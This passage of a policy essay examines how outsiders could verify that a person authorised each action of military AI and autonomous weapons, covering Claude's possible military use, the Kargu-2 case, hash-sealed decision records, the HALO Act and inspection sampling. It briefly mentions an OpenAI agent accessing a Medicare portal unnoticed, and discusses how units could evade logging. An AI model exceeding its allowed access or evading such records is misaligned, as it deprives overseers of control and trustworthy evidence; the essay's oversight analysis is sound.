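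In a Bloomberg interview in June 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International says the strike killed 156 people. Amodei also said that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. That may be correct if an officer chose the target, but a supplier can't check this if it doesn't know whether anyone used its model.

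The contractors that install the model on military systems are better placed to notice. They may have staff with security clearances working beside the users, but a contractor that reports its customer risks losing the next contract. Anthropic's experience suggests that even asking questions can have repercussions. One of its executives reportedly asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Michael then cited this as one reason for calling the company a risk, even though Amodei had already assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

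Inside the government, the unit's commander could read the logs, but her own compliance is in question. The Pentagon's inspector general could demand the logs, and the defence committees could ask for a classified briefing. Both are independent of the commander, but they would struggle to know when to look, because a forbidden prompt on a secret network leaves no trace outside it. They may be most likely to find out from a soldier or contractor who reports the breach, which makes protecting people who report more important than the wording of the ban.

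A contract could reduce this dependence on chance, for instance by letting a cleared auditor, acceptable to both sides, read a random sample of the logs and tell the supplier only whether the military had kept to the terms. The supplier would learn nothing about operations and would have no say in them. This wouldn't satisfy officials who object to any limit beyond the law, but it would address the worry about an executive approving strikes by phone. It would leave open the separate, technical problem of whether the logs could prove that a person had authorised an action.

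### Voluntary promises

Companies' record on other voluntary commitments gives some idea of how well they keep promises that nobody enforces. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. None concerned human authorisation of lethal force. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on these commitments, using what the companies had publicly disclosed.

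OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study measures how far an outsider could check each company's promises, and for most companies that was about halfway at best. A company that scored zero for protecting its weights may have excellent security that it prefers not to describe. A high score shows that a company published the right kind of evidence, but that evidence may be inaccurate. A promise about classified military work would probably score lower, because much of the evidence would be secret.

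A company can also change a promise instead of breaking it. Anthropic's safety policy once committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But an auditor who checked Anthropic against its policy in January and again in March could have found full compliance both times, even though the requirement had changed. Anyone who relies on a written policy therefore needs to compare its versions as well as check for breaches.

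The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has the same weakness. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Outside auditors would be an improvement on companies checking themselves. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and Trump called it only "morally binding". A company that never hired an auditor, or ignored the auditor's findings, would face no penalty under it.

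How much the audits prove will depend on who chooses the auditors, what they are allowed to see and whether they publish their findings. An auditor without access to classified networks could examine how a company trains its models and tests its agents, but couldn't tell whether an officer had approved a strike.

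## Could outsiders verify that a person authorised each action?

Outsiders currently have no reliable way to check that a person authorised every action an autonomous system took. Sealed electronic records would help, because an inspector could confirm that an approval command came before each recorded strike. It would be much harder to confirm that the records included every strike, or that the officers who gave the commands had exercised any judgment.

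### Why approvals are harder to check than missiles

If a treaty lets a country keep 100 missiles, inspectors who find 101 have found a breach. Human approval is harder to inspect because it depends on how an army uses a weapon. Under per-action authorisation, the drone in the valley finds a radar, tracks it, works out how to hit it and then waits for an officer to approve the strike. To make the drone autonomous, a technician only has to remove the approval step. An inspector who sees the approval setting switched on in March can't tell whether it was still on in April.

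Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want a ban on autonomous weapons. They thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and expected states to find any attempt to check far too intrusive. If all armed vehicles without a crew were banned, compliance would be much easier to verify, because most of these vehicles have no room for a crew. But that ban would also outlaw drones that a person flies by remote control.

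They were more hopeful about detecting the development of such weapons, because a powerful autonomous weapon would need large trials that are hard to hide. This seems less reassuring if the rules allow everything except the final decision to be automated. An army could openly test how well its drones find and track targets, with an officer approving each shot, and remove the officer only when war came.

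Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, even though these bans have no compliance measures. However, those weapons cause distinctive injuries that a doctor might recognise, whereas the damage from a strike doesn't show whether a person approved it.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known dispute over whether a person authorised a drone attack concerns the Kargu-2, a loitering munition made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it has a target, then dives and explodes. In 2020, Libya's Turkish-backed government in Tripoli was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar. UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya (2021) wrote that remotely piloted aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops.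 They added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

The experts' wording does not show that a drone chose a human victim by itself, although some news reports presented it that way. The first sentence mentions both piloted and autonomous aircraft, joined by "or", so it doesn't attribute any particular strike to a Kargu-2. The second describes what the drones could do without a radio link, but not whether their operators had one at the time. The passage gives no date, place or casualty for an autonomous strike. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the UN report does not state with certainty that such weapons killed anyone.

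STM denied that the drone attacked targets autonomously. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button and can cancel the attack at any time before it happens, according to EurAsian Times. He said the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart, and that "we are not there yet" on more advanced autonomy.

İsmail Demir, the Turkish official responsible for arms procurement, also denied the report, but he said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that Turkey had the technology to field this capability. The two denials therefore seem inconsistent about what the technology could do. Demir also said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order. But the UN experts were describing an operation by Libyan government forces with Turkish advisers, and the Libyans may have followed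 a different procedure.

Outsiders couldn't verify whether a person had authorised each action. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that an autonomous drone looks like any other, so witnesses on the ground couldn't have known whether it had a link to an operator. Even taking the drone apart might not have shown what it could do. The UN experts published few technical details and relied partly on confidential military sources, whom outsiders couldn't question. STM and Turkey had an interest in denying the story, particularly as the experts had also found that Turkey broke the embargo by supplying the drones.

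Even if the experts were right about the missing link, the strikes may still have been authorised. UNIDIR notes that the operators had programmed the drones for the mission, which is a form of human control. If a commander had approved attacks on any military vehicle along a certain road that afternoon, the strikes had standing authorisation. To establish this, an investigator would need to know what the commander approved, which wreckage could not show.

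STM now advertises a capability it denied in 2021. In May 2026, 20 Kargu drones under a single operator attacked targets with live warheads during a Turkish military exercise, and STM (2026) quotes Güleryüz as praising the "fully autonomous destruction of targets". This is weak evidence about 2020, since the company could have changed the software in the six years between. The operator's role is also unclear. Defence Industry Europe's *STM conducts Türkiye’s first live-ammunition swarm UAV test* describes another test in which the drones split into groups and attacked three targets at once "on a single command". That command could count as per-action authorisation if the operator had seen and selected the three targets, but not if he had only told the drones to begin. Foreign officers watched the May exercise, but they could not have told from the explosions whether the operator had selected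 the targets or only started the attack.

### Sealing a record of each decision

Since inspectors can't rule out an autonomous mode, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards whether a person had controlled a particular attack. Their method relies on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file in such a way that changing any part of the file would change the code. Applied to the radar that the drone finds at 14:20, it would work roughly like this:

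1. The officer's console records the images and data he sees, the commands he enters, and a video showing his hands on the controls. He and his commander each have a physical key containing an identity code, and the weapon won't operate without these keys.
2. When he orders the strike at 14:21, the system saves the part of the recording that led up to his order. The army keeps this file.
3. A device attached to the console calculates the file's hash and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because its hardware and software would be open for anyone to study.
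4. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fires, along with a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends its hash and time stamp to this box, to show that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit from time to time. They check that the boxes work and take away copies of the hashes and time stamps, but not the recordings.
6. If there is good reason to suspect that the strike was autonomous, the organisation asks for the recording. Its inspectors calculate the hash again and compare it with their copy.

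If the two hashes match, the army has not changed the recording since the device sealed it. An order given after the weapon fired can't have caused the shot. The army therefore couldn't invent an approval later. In the grid of incidents, this would help inspectors distinguish a valid approval from one that a commander gave afterwards.

Gubrud and Altmann presented the method as a sketch, and some details need more work. The Kargu-2 and the drone in the valley destroy themselves when they attack, so the glass box on board would be lost. It could transmit its data just before impact if the link was working. Inspectors could also count the remaining drones. If a unit had 100 registered drones in January and has 60 in June, its records should account for the other 40. This brings back some of the simplicity of counting missiles, although the unit would also have to document drones that crashed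 or that the enemy shot down.

Showing inspectors only part of a recording is also difficult. Gubrud and Altmann want states to be able to reveal selected details, but one hash for a whole file can be checked only against the whole file. The army could instead hash the video, the commands and the officer's identity separately, then seal those hashes together. It would need to add random characters to short items such as names before hashing them, because otherwise someone could hash every name on a list of officers and look for a match.

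They also say that a thief who stole the organisation's database would obtain only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but the time stamps would show how many attacks an army had made and when. The risk is smaller if inspectors collect the data months later, but this would delay any investigation.

The same method would probably be easier to use with software agents, because no explosion would destroy the evidence and the agent would usually have a working connection. When a shop's owner approves a recall email, the program that controls the agent's tools could hash the message he saw together with his approval, and send the hash to an outside auditor before releasing the email. The auditor would still need to know that the agent had no other way to send emails. Somebody would also have to look at the records. Evidence that OpenAI's agent had accessed the Medicare portal was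 in the company's logs for weeks before the company noticed it.

### The records that the HALO Act would require

The HALO Act, still before the U.S. Senate, would create some of the evidence that this method needs. Each weapon it covers would have to record "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". The records would also have to identify the designated commander and be detailed enough for a later review of whether the engagement complied with the rules. Before the Pentagon fielded most of these weapons, senior officials would have to confirm that the weapons had secure logging.

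This duty would cover semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, which matters because a technician can convert one into the other. Recording the operator's actions is more useful than naming a commander who may never have seen the target.

The bill has a strong penalty for missing records. Within 180 days of taking effect, it would require the Secretary of Defense to review every covered weapon in use and tell Congress in writing whether each one complied. He would have to stop using any weapon he couldn't certify. But his plan for fixing it could include a justification for continuing to use it, and it is unclear from the bill how both provisions could apply at once.

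However, the records would give outsiders little to inspect. Pentagon staff with the right clearance would have to be able to audit the weapon's technology and data sources, but the bill does not mention independent inspectors. It also sets no minimum time for keeping the records and doesn't require a sealed copy outside the Pentagon. Depositing hashes of the records with the inspector general or the congressional defence committees would be an inexpensive improvement. The Pentagon could still keep the contents secret, but any later changes to them would be detectable.

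Systems exempt from the record-keeping duty would include cyber weapons, certain missile defences, and software whose sole purpose and outcome is to identify potential targets. If such software drew up a drone's target list, an investigator might learn who approved the list but not why a particular house was on it.

### How many records should inspectors open?

Suppose an army records 10,000 strikes in a year, 10 of them unauthorised. A computer could compare the time stamps on all of them and find any shot without an earlier order. But a person would have to open the recordings to learn whether the officer had the necessary authority or could see the target. Gubrud and Altmann would open a record only when there was evidence of a breach. Random inspections would also help, because many unauthorised strikes would never give anyone a reason to complain.

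If an inspector opens 300 of the 10,000 recordings at random, each unauthorised strike has a 97% chance of being left out of her sample. The chance that she misses all 10 is about $0.97^{10}$, or 74%, so she has a 26% chance of finding at least one. In general, if there are $N$ recordings, $K$ of them unauthorised, and she opens $n$, her chance of finding at least one is approximately

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^K.$$

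For a 95% chance, she would have to open about 2,600. The table shows how the number of unauthorised strikes changes the result.

| Recordings opened | 1 unauthorised | 10 unauthorised | 100 unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 2,600 | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 9,500 | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A small sample is therefore likely to reveal widespread violations but miss rare ones. This makes it hard to check compliance with a rule that allows no unauthorised actions, because an inspector would need to open nearly every recording to have a 95% chance of catching a single breach. If each recording took 20 minutes to examine, 300 would take 100 hours and 9,500 would take more than 3,000 hours.

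She could do much better by choosing where to look. Suppose the enemy jammed communications during 500 of the strikes, and those 500 included 8 of the 10 unauthorised ones. If she opened 150 of the 500, she would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one unauthorised strike. She could also look at strikes near the end of an approved period, strikes by units that had just updated their software, and strikes whose officers took two seconds to decide.

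Repeated inspections also help to deter violations. If the army makes 10 unauthorised strikes a year and the inspector opens 300 random recordings a year, she has a 78% chance of finding at least one of those strikes within five years. That risk may deter a commander who expects to stay in the army for twenty years.

### What the records would leave unproved

All these percentages are valid only if the records include every strike. A unit could switch off the recorder, use an unregistered drone, or connect a drone to a second console, and no sample of the existing records would reveal it.

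Engineers could prevent some of this by designing the drone so that its warhead gets power only while the glass box is working, which would make it difficult to fire without leaving a record. Armies might object that a broken recorder would then disable the weapon. A state could also keep a secret stock of drones without recorders, so inspectors would have to compare purchases and stocks with the register. Gubrud and Altmann's shorter article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, combines sealed records with routine inspections of the places where states develop, make, store and use such weapons. It relies on national intelligence to find prohibited programmes large enough to threaten other countries.

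Records can also be false from the start. A hash shows that nobody changed a file after the device sealed it, but not that the file was accurate when sealed. If a commander leaves her key in the console, a lieutenant can use it to give an order that appears to have her authority. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person. Video of the operator helps, and inspectors could compare it with duty rosters or door records. Testimony from people who were in the room would be better evidence than any of these.

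Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a practice than a single lapse. If 20 people know that a brigade has switched off its approval step, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only two people know about one unauthorised strike, the chance is about 10%. Gubrud and Altmann propose that national laws make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting violations, which might raise these chances.

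The HALO Act would let soldiers and others who work with military AI report concerns to oversight officials, confidentially or anonymously where appropriate. But it says that confidentiality "shall not extend to significant misconduct, including violations of law". If this means the whistleblower's own misconduct, the exception makes some sense, though it could discourage an officer who took part in a strike from reporting it. If it means the misconduct being reported, people would lose confidentiality when they reported the most serious violations. Congress would need to clarify which it meant.

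An approval may involve no real judgment even if the record of it is complete and genuine. A recording can show that the officer had no usable image, or that he approved 30 targets in a minute, but not what he was thinking.

Gubrud and Altmann try to solve this with a strict standard for the commander. She must have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful without relying on the machine's assessment, target recognition or processing of raw data. An inspector could check some of this from the recording. But the standard may be impossible to meet for the drone in the valley, because a person can't interpret radar emissions until a computer has processed them. Exercises with deliberately wrong proposals would be better evidence of whether officers use their judgment, and outside inspectors could help choose the mistakes. Under the HALO Act, tests "may" cover whether operators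 have enough time and can reject recommendations, so the Pentagon could omit these checks.

Secrecy could defeat this arrangement. A recording of a strike might expose an informant, a sensor's range or a weakness in the drone, so the army would want the right to withhold some recordings. Suppose it may withhold 5% of the 10,000 recordings, or 500. It could include all 10 unauthorised strikes in those 500, and the inspector would find none of them even if she opened the other 9,500.

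A treaty could require the army to choose which recordings it will withhold before it learns which ones the inspector wants, but an army that knows its own violations could still withhold the recordings that show them. A better solution is to let a cleared auditor examine the withheld recordings, though states reluctant to accept any limit on autonomous weapons may not agree to this. Gubrud and Altmann assume that states in a treaty would allow inspections that revealed little and didn't cost too much, but no technical design can guarantee that they would.
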